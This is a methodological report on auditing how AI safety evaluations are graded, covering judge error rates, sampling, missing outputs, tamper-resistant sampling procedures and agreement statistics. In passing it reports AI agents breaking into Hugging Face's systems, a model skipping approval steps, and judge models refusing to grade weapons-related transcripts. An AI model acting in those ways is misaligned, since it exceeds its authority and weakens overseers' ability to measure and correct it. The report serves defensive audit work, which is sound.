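# Auditing the grading of AI safety evaluations: rater and judge agreement, sample sizes and re-grading

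## Grading errors and the case used throughout

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something it should not, such as giving usable instructions for a violent crime or deleting a user's files without permission. The tester sends the model a large set of prompts or tasks, records each output (a single reply, or the full transcript of a longer task) and grades it as safe or unsafe. The developer publishes the share of outputs graded unsafe, and grading errors can make that rate inaccurate.

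Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the strengths of three common kinds of grader. A programmatic checker is a fixed program that looks for a particular string, runs a test or inspects the final state of a system. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can misgrade a valid output that takes a form its programmer did not expect. A judge model, or judge, is a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs. It can grade free text at scale, but it can give different verdicts on the same output and needs to be calibrated against human raters. Human raters are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

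Grading errors can change a score substantially. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. A researcher then found several problems, including a checker that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive software setup around the model, the score rose to 95%. CORE-Bench measures capability, not safety, but the failure rate in a safety evaluation depends on the grader in the same way.

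Developers with thousands of outputs to grade mostly use judges. According to Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), they usually justify this by having experts rate a small, convenient set of outputs. If the judge agrees with the experts often enough, it then grades alone. Kim thinks this may be enough for low-stakes benchmarking, but not for safety auditing or regulatory assessment, where an undetected error has consequences. An auditor therefore re-grades a sample of the outputs that the developer's grader has already scored. For each output, the auditor obtains a reference label, meaning a verdict that the audit treats as correct, usually from trained human raters, and compares it with the grader's score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, likewise asks testers to validate automated scores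 against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

This is urgent in late 2026 because six large AI developers have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors cannot rely only on what developers publish, because the "system cards" released with new models can give little detail on how the developer reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

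### The running case

The case is fictional. A developer has collected 10,000 outputs from a model. The developer's judge flags 200 of them as unsafe, so the developer reports a failure rate of 2.0%. An outside auditor has all the outputs and the judge's verdicts, and can re-grade up to 500 of the outputs.

Suppose for the moment that someone could attach a correct label to every one of the 10,000 outputs. The result would be this:

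| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the output | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Judge leaves it unflagged | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 238 | 9,762 | 10,000 |

No real auditor sees this table. The auditor knows only the right-hand column and has to estimate the rest from 500 labels. Four quantities derived from the table come up constantly:

- The failure rate, or prevalence, is the share of all outputs that are truly unsafe: 238 / 10,000 = 2.38%.
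- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe: 140 / 200 = 70%.
- Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge flags: 140 / 238 = 58.8%.
- Specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that the judge leaves unflagged: 9,702 / 9,762 = 99.4%.

All four use "unsafe" as the positive class. Some papers do the reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "correct" as the positive class. Moving between the two conventions swaps sensitivity and specificity.

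A judge's false negative rate should be calculated over unsafe outputs only. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge and describes this as missing one violation in ten, but the figure is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses in the validation sample, including the safe ones. The other published figures imply that about 195 of the 270 were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of violations. The discrepancy is modest only because most of the sample was unsafe. It would be much larger in the running case, where 98 misses out of 10,000 outputs would give a "false negative rate" of 1% even though the judge misses 41% of the unsafe outputs.

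A judge with 99.4% specificity is wrong about three in ten of the outputs it flags, because safe outputs outnumber unsafe ones by 41 to 1. Its 0.6% error rate on safe outputs produces 60 false alarms, compared with 140 real failures flagged. False alarms make up a larger share of flagged outputs when failures are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in a thousand violates a policy, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand makes roughly half of all flags mistaken.

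### How the two kinds of error cancel

The developer's rate of 2.0% is close to the true 2.38%, even though the judge missed 98 of the 238 unsafe outputs. The judge also flagged 60 safe outputs as unsafe, which offset most of the misses. The net error is an undercount of 38 outputs in 10,000, or 0.38 percentage points.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives the general relation, which in the terms used here is:

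reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For the running case this is 0.588 × 2.38% + 0.0061 × 97.62%, or 1.4% from real failures plus 0.6% from false alarms. Misses grow with the number of unsafe outputs and false alarms with the number of safe ones, so the balance between them depends on the model under test as well as on the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the true failure rate at which the two cancel. For this judge it is about 1.5%. The judge overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. If its error rates stayed the same, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would be measured at 0.9%, and a model with a true rate of 10% at 6.4%. A developer who had checked the judge on the first model and found that it slightly overstated the failure rate would be wrong to expect the same for the second.

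The judge's errors also make differences between models look smaller. The formula implies that any true difference in failure rates is multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here J is 0.58, so if a new version of the model truly cut its failure rate by one percentage point, the cut would appear to be only 0.58 points.

Grading errors can cancel exactly in real data. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) used Zephyr, a small open-source language model, to label 500 tweets as hateful or not. By the dataset's own labels, 43.0% of the tweets were hateful, and Zephyr's labels gave the same figure. But Zephyr had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones, or 68 errors in each direction. Comparing only the two totals would not have revealed these errors.

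These errors may not matter much if the developer claims only that the total is "about 2%". But developers also use flagged outputs to find out what is going wrong. In the running case, 30% of the flagged outputs are not failures, and 98 real failures were not flagged. If most of those 98 are of one type, such as requests in a language the judge handles poorly, the breakdown by type will be badly wrong even though the total is close.

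An auditor also cannot assume that wrong passes and wrong flags will even roughly balance. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses that it passed as safe. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite lean in an industry benchmark's judge, which passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula above, such a judge would give a model with no unsafe outputs an unsafe rate of 37.9%. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to take the benchmark's unsafe rates as precise point estimates.

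Very low reported rates deserve particular suspicion. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored a working transaction agent and caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. When a judge like that flags nothing, its count of zero can't be scaled up to estimate the true rate, which remains largely unknown until people label some of the unflagged outputs.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

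Even an auditor with excellent raters ends up with an estimate. Five separate things make it uncertain, and they respond to different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is the choice of outputs. The auditor samples 500 of the 10,000 outputs, and a different 500 would give a somewhat different answer. The developer's prompts are also a selection from all the prompts the test could have used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. An estimate for the wider population needs a larger margin of error, because it has to allow for which questions happened to be in the set.

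The model's own randomness is another source of noise. The same prompt, sent twice, can produce one safe output and one unsafe one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and measures it separately from the noise of sampling questions. Setting the model's temperature (which governs how randomly it picks words) to zero does not remove it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs still vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests. This noise doesn't affect the narrow claim that 2.0% of these 10,000 recorded outputs are unsafe, since the outputs already exist, but it does affect any claim about how the model behaves in general.

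The grader's verdict can also vary at random when the same case is graded again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judge models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. The judges were small and are now old, and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so a current judge deciding between safe and unsafe may well be more consistent. Taking the majority verdict from repeated calls helps, and in that experiment it took 11 repeats on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) points out that averaging treats all variation as noise, when some of it may reflect an output that experts would also interpret in different ways.

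Repeating the grading does not reduce the grader's bias, meaning the errors it makes every time. A judge that fails to recognise a harmful answer written as a short story will probably fail on all 11 runs. Grading more outputs does not help either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds error that collecting more items cannot reduce. This error can be large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran three judges over 141 safety items with varied instructions and temperatures, and found that disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of all the variation, against 4% for the wording of the instructions. Reference labels are the remedy for bias because they add information that the judge does not have.

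Those labels contain errors of their own. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator relabelled 124 responses after an interval and gave 115 of them (93%) the same label as before. That sample leaned towards hard cases, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary outputs. But in the running case, if raters wrongly called even 1% of the safe, unflagged outputs unsafe, re-grading all the unflagged outputs would turn up 97 false misses alongside the 98 real ones, and the judge would appear to miss about twice as many unsafe outputs as it does.

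### What a 95% confidence interval means

Auditors usually express uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate. Suppose the auditor draws 500 of the 10,000 outputs at random and the raters find 12 of them unsafe, about the number expected from the table. The estimate is 2.4%, and a standard formula gives an interval from about 1.4% to 4.1%.

The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. If 1,000 auditors each drew a separate random sample of 500 from the same outputs and calculated an interval in the same way, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate of 2.38%. The other 50 or so auditors would be wrong and would have no way of telling. The interval from 1.4% to 4.1% is therefore a reasonable statement of what 500 labels can support, and it is consistent with both the developer's 2.0% and a rate twice as high.

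An interval allows only for the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation, and most formulas include only sampling. If the developer treated the 10,000 outputs as a sample of the model's behaviour, the interval around the reported 2.0% would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. This is much narrower than the auditor's interval, but it excludes the true rate of 2.38%. The calculation is correct, but it estimates how often the judge flags an output, not how often an output is unsafe. With 100,000 outputs and the same share flagged, the interval would narrow to between 1.9% and 2.1%, and its upper end would be further from the true rate. Messing found that, in the safety example, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value 80% of the time, while intervals that also allowed for the choice of judge, instructions and temperature contained it 93% of the time.

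## Fixing the claim and securing every output

A developer's statement that "2.0% of outputs were unsafe" doesn't specify which outputs it covers, what counts as one unit, what "unsafe" means or, if the grader gives scores, which score marks a failure. An auditor should get the developer to settle these points in writing before re-grading begins. Otherwise the developer can respond to a bad result by saying that the claim meant something narrower.

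In the running case, the narrowest useful claim would be that 2.0% of the 10,000 outputs this version of the model produced on this prompt set meet this written definition of unsafe. Re-grading can check that claim, but not how often the model misbehaves for its users, because their requests differ from the ones in the prompt set.

Counting failures by prompt instead of by attempt can change the failure rate by a factor of ten. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts. The 238 truly unsafe outputs are 2.38% of attempts. The model fails at least once on 2.4% of prompts if those outputs all come from the same 24 prompts, and on 23.8% if each comes from a different prompt.

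For longer tests, the unit may be a whole scenario. Petri, an open-source testing tool, has one AI model invent a situation and play both the user and the software environment while the model under test responds. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The simulating model can rewind and try the scenario another way, producing several branches. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) scored each branch separately in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. One comparison included only branches that followed the scenario's instructions about as closely as the first. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the most concerning of these branches in each test averaged 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 0.23 for tests with a single branch. The branching tests were also much longer, which may account for part of the difference.

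Scores need a cut-off, and the written definition determines what each cut-off captures. Petri's instructions cap the score at 5 when a model talks about harmful intentions without acting on them, so talk alone can count as a failure with a cut-off of 5 but not with a cut-off of 6. The choice of judge also matters. In one set of tests of Claude Opus 4.8, two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far the model had disregarded its standing instructions, for example by skipping an approval step. Claude Opus 5 never gave more than 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 5 or more to 17 transcripts, so with a cut-off of 5 the developer could report either no failures or 17.

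### How outputs go missing

The sampling frame is the complete list of outputs from which the auditor draws a sample. An output missing from the list cannot be selected for re-grading.

Some gaps arise before the model produces any output. Ahlqvist and colleagues started with 181 published scenarios and removed 32, some because they triggered content filters. That was reasonable for a study of how realistic tests are, but a failure rate based on the other 149 would leave out some of the scenarios most likely to produce a dangerous output.

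Other outputs disappear during the run. A long task may crash or reach a time limit, and if the model is more likely to do something unsafe in long tasks, dropping the unfinished ones lowers the measured failure rate. Retries cause a similar problem when the software overwrites the first attempt with the second. Under Petri's instructions for scoring whether a model realises it is being tested, any sign counts, even if a later retry removes it. A developer could reasonably choose a different rule, but the auditor needs to know which one applied.

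Failed parses are harder to notice. A program usually extracts the verdict from the grader's or the model's text, and when it finds none it may fill in a default. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that their program could parse only 44% of one model's answers to a truthfulness test and had marked the other 56% as incorrect. In a safety evaluation, a default of "safe" would lower the failure rate, and the rate alone would not reveal the error. Li and colleagues propose relying on a program's scores only if it can parse at least 95% of answers. That threshold is too lenient when failures are rare. In the running case, it would allow 500 unparsed outputs, more than twice the number that are truly unsafe.

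Judges can also refuse to grade. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked two judges to rate 893 transcripts, Claude Opus 5 declined 126 (14%), mostly about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. The judges were rating the conduct of the simulating model, not the safety of the model under test, but a judge that refuses transcripts about weapons would presumably do so in either role. The refused transcripts came from 33 scenarios, so whole topics could drop out of an average. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the other judge's score when only one judge refused, and dropped transcripts that had no score.

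For their main comparisons between testing methods, they instead removed a judge's scores for a scenario under all the methods if that judge refused it under any one of them. This keeps the comparison fair, but an absolute failure rate still omits the refused scenarios.

Human ratings can be incomplete too. In the same study, the annotator skipped seven of the 72 transcripts selected for human rating because they were in a language the annotator could not assess.

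### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can find out how much a gap could matter by assuming the worst about it. Suppose the developer really collected 10,050 outputs and dropped 50 that the judge refused to grade. The 10,000 outputs on the list include 238 unsafe ones. With U unsafe outputs among N listed ones, and M missing, the true rate must lie between these limits:

lowest rate = U / (N + M) = 238 / 10,050 = 2.37%

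highest rate = (U + M) / (N + M) = 288 / 10,050 = 2.87%

If they were all failures, the 50 missing outputs could add about half a percentage point to a rate of 2.4%, or a fifth more failures than the list contains. The gap between the lower and upper limits on the rate always equals the missing share of all outputs, regardless of how good the grading is.

These limits are not a confidence interval. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for audits in general in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, and apply the same reasoning to outputs that nobody has checked yet. If the auditor re-grades 500 of the 10,000 outputs and finds 12 unsafe, those labels alone establish only that the rate is between 0.12% and 95.12%, since the other 9,500 could all be safe or all be unsafe. The auditor can narrow this to between 1.4% and 4.1% only because the 500 were chosen at random.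 The auditor cannot narrow the limits for missing outputs this way, because those outputs did not go missing at random.

The auditor has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty. Adding 50 possible failures to the top of the sampling interval, and none to the bottom, gives a range from 1.4% to 4.6%.

It is better to grade all 50 missing outputs than to assume how many are unsafe. Grading them would use only a tenth of the auditor's budget and leave none missing. Treating them all as unsafe may seem unfair, and the rate would be 2.6% if half were unsafe, but nothing in the remaining data supports half over any other share. When more outputs are missing, the auditor needs to grade a random sample of them. For example, if a judge refused 14% of the outputs, as Opus 5 did, and 2.4% of the rest were unsafe, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, which is too wide a range to be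 useful.

### A procedure the developer cannot steer

Even a complete list is of limited use if the developer can predict or influence which outputs the auditor will examine. The following steps are ordered to prevent that.

1. The developer compiles one row for every attempt, including crashes, retries, refusals and unreadable verdicts. Each row holds an identifier, the prompt, the output and the judge's verdict.
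2. The developer freezes the file and gives the auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The auditor compares the number of rows with records kept for other purposes, such as the log of requests to the model or the bill for computing.
4. Both sides then obtain a random seed, the number that determines which rows a sampling program picks. It comes from a public source that they named in advance and that neither controls, such as the next day's lottery draw.
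5. The auditor runs the sampling program, which both sides have also fixed in advance. Anyone with the file and the seed can repeat the draw.
6. Raters see the prompt and the output, but not the judge's verdict.
7. The auditor logs every sampled output that nobody could grade, with the reason, and does not quietly replace it with an easier one.

If a developer knew the seed before the list was final, they could work out which rows the program would pick and clean them up. An auditor who chose the seed after seeing the outputs could try several and keep the most convenient sample.

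The hash shows only that the file has not changed since the developer froze it. It can't reveal rows the developer removed earlier, so the audit relies heavily on the third step to detect them. An outsider depends on the developer most in that step, because the developer usually keeps the request log as well.

Hiding verdicts takes some care. In the human ratings by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the annotator did not know which model or testing method had produced a transcript, but read the judges' scores and explanations while rating it, which could have pulled the ratings towards the judges' scores. The paper also discloses that eight of the ratings, all for the same model, predate the software that hid the model's name. An auditor should log exceptions like these.

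### Failures in the audit's own software

The audit's own software can fail without any visible sign. Li and colleagues documented five kinds of such fault in their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two small open models. They altered the wording of test items and checked whether the score changed only when it should. This method differs from re-grading, but each kind of fault has a close counterpart there.

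| Fault | What happened in the case study | Counterpart in re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Change that never takes effect | The program altered the answer labels, but on two benchmarks the scoring code never read the altered version | The auditor examines a new version of the judge's instructions while the judge runs on the old one |
| Failed extraction | The program marked 56% of answers incorrect because it could not read them | Unreadable verdicts count as "safe" |
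| Wrong scoring rule | A fairness score of 0.99 actually meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | The code swaps "safe" and "unsafe" |
| Broken pairing | The uncertainty calculation resampled original and altered items separately | The calculation separates a judge's verdict from the reference label for the same output |
| Ambiguous measure | A score that did not move could mean a fair model or a broken test | Zero flags could mean a safe model or a judge that flags nothing |

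Li and colleagues introduced one of the faults while repairing another. Their new code looked up the probabilities of two answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither answer was there, so the code defaulted to the most common category. The results looked plausible, and the team found the fault only by inspecting the raw probabilities. This is a small case study, and they don't claim that their list of faults is complete or that other audits fail in the same proportions. But it is a good reason to inspect raw outputs again after every fix.

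They recommend publishing a log of every fault, including when and how someone found it, which results it affected, how far it moved the headline figure, and whether it came from the original code or from a repair. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure, adds the useful rule that the record of whether a failure occurred should be kept separate from any estimate of its effect. A fault belongs in the log even when nobody can measure its effect, for instance because the original settings are lost.

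### What auditors can see in 2026

An auditor needs access to follow such a procedure, and in 2026 that access depends mostly on agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the widest access so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

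In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "training and evaluation data", source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Critics consider the terms too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

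One of Apollo's terms limits what it can report about missing outputs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that the team had discarded some failed runs, Apollo would need the run logs or OpenAI's attestation to report it. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could disclose that.

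Non-public material can change an auditor's conclusions. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. In METR's October review of a later Anthropic risk report, examples missing from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though METR still judged the risk to be low. Redaction can also limit what readers learn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates in November.

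Auditors need enough time as well as access. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, and one researcher described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. Having people carefully read a modest random sample would give a more defensible failure rate than having AI agents read everything.

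Recent AI laws give few details about how to carry out audits or evaluations. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to commission an audit. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them but, as Li and colleagues note, does not prescribe a particular benchmark. Neither the California law nor the EU's evaluation duty sets a sample size or a sampling method.

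The reported terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements also cover access and publication but not sampling. An auditor therefore has to negotiate a contract that provides a row for every attempt, access to the request log, a seed drawn after the freeze, and the right to publish the basic counts without redaction. Those counts are the numbers of outputs listed, missing, sampled, excluded and found unsafe, and they seem unlikely to reveal any trade secret.

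## Measuring how well graders agree

Once raters have labelled the sampled outputs, the auditor can compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the two match. In the running case it is (140 + 9,702) / 10,000 = 98.4%, even though the judge misses 41% of the unsafe outputs. A judge that never flagged anything would score 97.6%, because 97.6% of the outputs are truly safe.

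Agreement coefficients are meant to exclude the agreement that graders would reach by chance. They define chance agreement differently, and their values differ greatly when failures are rare. In the table for the running case, one common coefficient is 0.63 and another is 0.98.

### What each coefficient counts as chance

Most of the coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

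A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned "unsafe" verdicts at random but at its own observed rate. The judge flags 2.00% of outputs and 2.38% are unsafe according to the reference labels, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.0238 + 0.98 × 0.9762 = 95.7%. Observed agreement is 98.42%, so kappa is (0.9842 − 0.9572) / (1 − 0.9572) = 0.63.

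| Coefficient | What counts as chance | When it applies | Running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Nothing | Any two graders | 0.984 |
| Cohen's kappa | Random verdicts at each grader's own rate | The same two graders throughout | 0.63 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Random verdicts at the graders' average rate | Two or more raters, who may differ between outputs | 0.63 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a small-sample adjustment | Any number of raters, missing ratings, ordered scales | 0.63 |
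| Gwet's AC1 | Coin-flip guesses on some of the outputs | Two or more raters, unordered categories | 0.98 |
| Intraclass correlation | No chance term; compares sources of variation | Numerical scores | Not applicable |

Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over all pairs of raters. If two raters call an output unsafe and a third calls it safe, one pair out of three agrees. Klein (2018) points out in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* that the name is misleading, because Fleiss extended an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all raters' labels pooled together, which makes it suitable when different people label different outputs.

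Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings, although it drops any output that only one rater labelled. Klein cites evidence that a closely related approach, which also keeps outputs with missing ratings, is less biased than discarding them when the ratings are missing completely at random. Klein knows of no studies of other patterns of missing ratings. In safety data, ratings are often not missing at random, for example when judges refuse to grade transcripts about weapons.

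Ordered scales need weights that give partial credit for near misses. On a four-point severity scale, two grades one step apart count as 0.67 of an agreement with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights. Klein describes a framework, developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, that extends all these chance-corrected coefficients to handle weights, missing ratings and any number of raters. An auditor who uses it can choose a coefficient mainly by how it defines chance agreement. The auditor should set the weights before seeing any labels.

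Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, assumes that graders guess on only some outputs. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) defines chance agreement as the probability that at least one grader guesses, multiplied by the one-half probability that the two then match. The probability of a guess can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "unsafe" verdicts. This expression is 1 when half the verdicts are "unsafe" and close to 0 when very few are. Here π is 2.19%, so the estimated probability of a guess is 8.6% and chance agreement is half that, 4.3%. AC1 is therefore (0.9842 − 0.0428) / (1 − 0.0428) = 0.98.

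### How the failure rate changes the coefficients

Suppose the developer uses the same judge on several models, the judge's sensitivity stays at 58.8% and its specificity at 99.4%, and only the true failure rate differs between the models.

| True failure rate | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
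| 2.38% | 98.4% | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 95.3% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 79.1% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

This is the prevalence effect. If the developer cut the model's failure rate from 2.38% to 0.5%, kappa would fall from 0.63 to 0.41, making the unchanged judge look much worse. Raw agreement and AC1 would rise slightly. Kappa measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to kappa on another, and a test set that is half unsafe is a poor guide to kappa in a deployment where failures are rare.

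Kappa also has a bias effect. When one grader says "unsafe" more often than the other, Cohen's chance agreement falls, which raises kappa for the same number of disagreements. In Kotte's 500 tweets, where Zephyr made 68 errors in each direction, kappa is 0.45. If all 136 errors had been missed hateful tweets, kappa would have been 0.48, even though Zephyr would have undercounted hateful tweets by 27% of the whole sample. Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa would have been 0.45 in both cases because they use the graders' average rate. In the running case, moving all 158 errors to one side changes kappa by only about 0.001.

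### Kappa or AC1

The argument for AC1 is that kappa can be low even when graders almost always agree. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03 and Cohen's kappa is about −0.02. AC1 is 0.94, which Gwet considers much closer to what a reader would expect.

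Gwet also derives why this happens. If each rater is equally accurate on both classes, and whether one rater is right is independent of whether the other is, raw agreement does not depend on how common the trait is, but kappa falls toward zero as the trait becomes very rare or nearly universal. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time have a kappa of 0.81 when half the outputs are unsafe, but only 0.28 at the running case's failure rate.

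The same problem occurs in real medical data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* looked at diagnoses of personality disorders. Pairs of raters agreed on schizoid personality disorder 88% to 100% of the time, yet the lowest kappa was 0.565, against 0.757 for AC1. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also favour AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, for which three people assessed the quality of 57 clinical trials. One attraction of AC1 is that its estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 50%, whereas kappa's can approach 100%.

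For safety audits, though, there is a good case that kappa's low values are informative. Gwet's two raters never agreed on a negative case. If "negative" meant "unsafe", they would have flagged seven outputs between them without agreeing on any, and an auditor would want to know that. Similarly, when only 2.38% of outputs are unsafe, two raters who are each right 95% of the time have a kappa of 0.28. That fairly describes how reliable their flags are, because each rater flags about 7% of outputs and two-thirds of those flags are wrong.

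AC1 also depends on Gwet's assumption that any verdict that is not a guess is correct. Under this assumption, the 98 misses of unsafe outputs in the running case would all have to be wrong guesses. The assumption suits judge models badly because they also make consistent errors.

A useless judge can still have a high AC1. In the running example, a judge that flagged nothing would have an AC1 of 0.98, and one that flagged 200 outputs at random would average 0.96. Kappa would be zero for the first and about zero for the second. So kappa seems the better choice when failures are rare, provided the auditor also reports the failure rate. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that values of kappa and AC1 are not comparable, so a developer can't show that a judge has improved by comparing the old version's kappa with the new version's AC1.

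### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Agreement coefficients don't show whether a judge's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. If the judge had made 60 misses and 98 false alarms, instead of 98 misses and 60 false alarms, raw agreement, kappa and AC1 would be the same, because swapping the two graders doesn't change these measures. But sensitivity would be 70% instead of 58.8%, and the judge would overstate the failure rate instead of understating it.

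An audit report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity beside any agreement coefficient. Youden's J, their sum minus one, combines them in a single number. J does not change with the failure rate because sensitivity is calculated only from unsafe outputs and specificity only from safe ones. If the number of safe outputs doubled and the judge handled the new ones as it handled the old, correct passes and false alarms would both double, so specificity and J would stay the same.

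This holds only if the judge's error rates stay fixed, and they may not. A safer model may fail rarely but in subtler ways that the judge misses more often, which would lower both sensitivity and J. An auditor should measure the judge's error rates again for each new model.

*Balanced Accuracy* argues for choosing the judge with the highest J, because that judge will understate real differences between models the least. In one of its examples, two judges graded 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of them violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable outputs, while Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), and its kappa also works out higher (0.42 against 0.38), but Judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

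The paper also reports a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest J was the one that ranked models best in 75% of the choices, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy. The simulation did not include kappa, and it drew judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so many of the judges were far worse than any a developer would use.

J also has a weakness when failures are rare, because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. If specificity in the running case fell by one percentage point, J would fall by only 0.01, but the judge would wrongly flag another 98 outputs and the reported failure rate would rise from 2.0% to 3.0%. This is a good reason to publish sensitivity and specificity alongside J. *Balanced Accuracy* also objects that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. But reference labels only approximate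 the truth, and agreement coefficients remain useful for checking whether the human raters agree with one another.

### How precise kappa is with 500 labels

The auditor has to estimate all of this from a sample. An approximate standard error for kappa, which treats chance agreement as known, is:

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n] / (1 − chance agreement)

With 500 outputs chosen at random, the standard error is √(0.9842 × 0.0158 / 500) / 0.0428 = 0.13. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 0.63 ± 0.26, or 0.38 to 0.89. The fuller formula Klein gives, which also allows for error in estimating chance agreement, narrows the interval only to ± 0.24.

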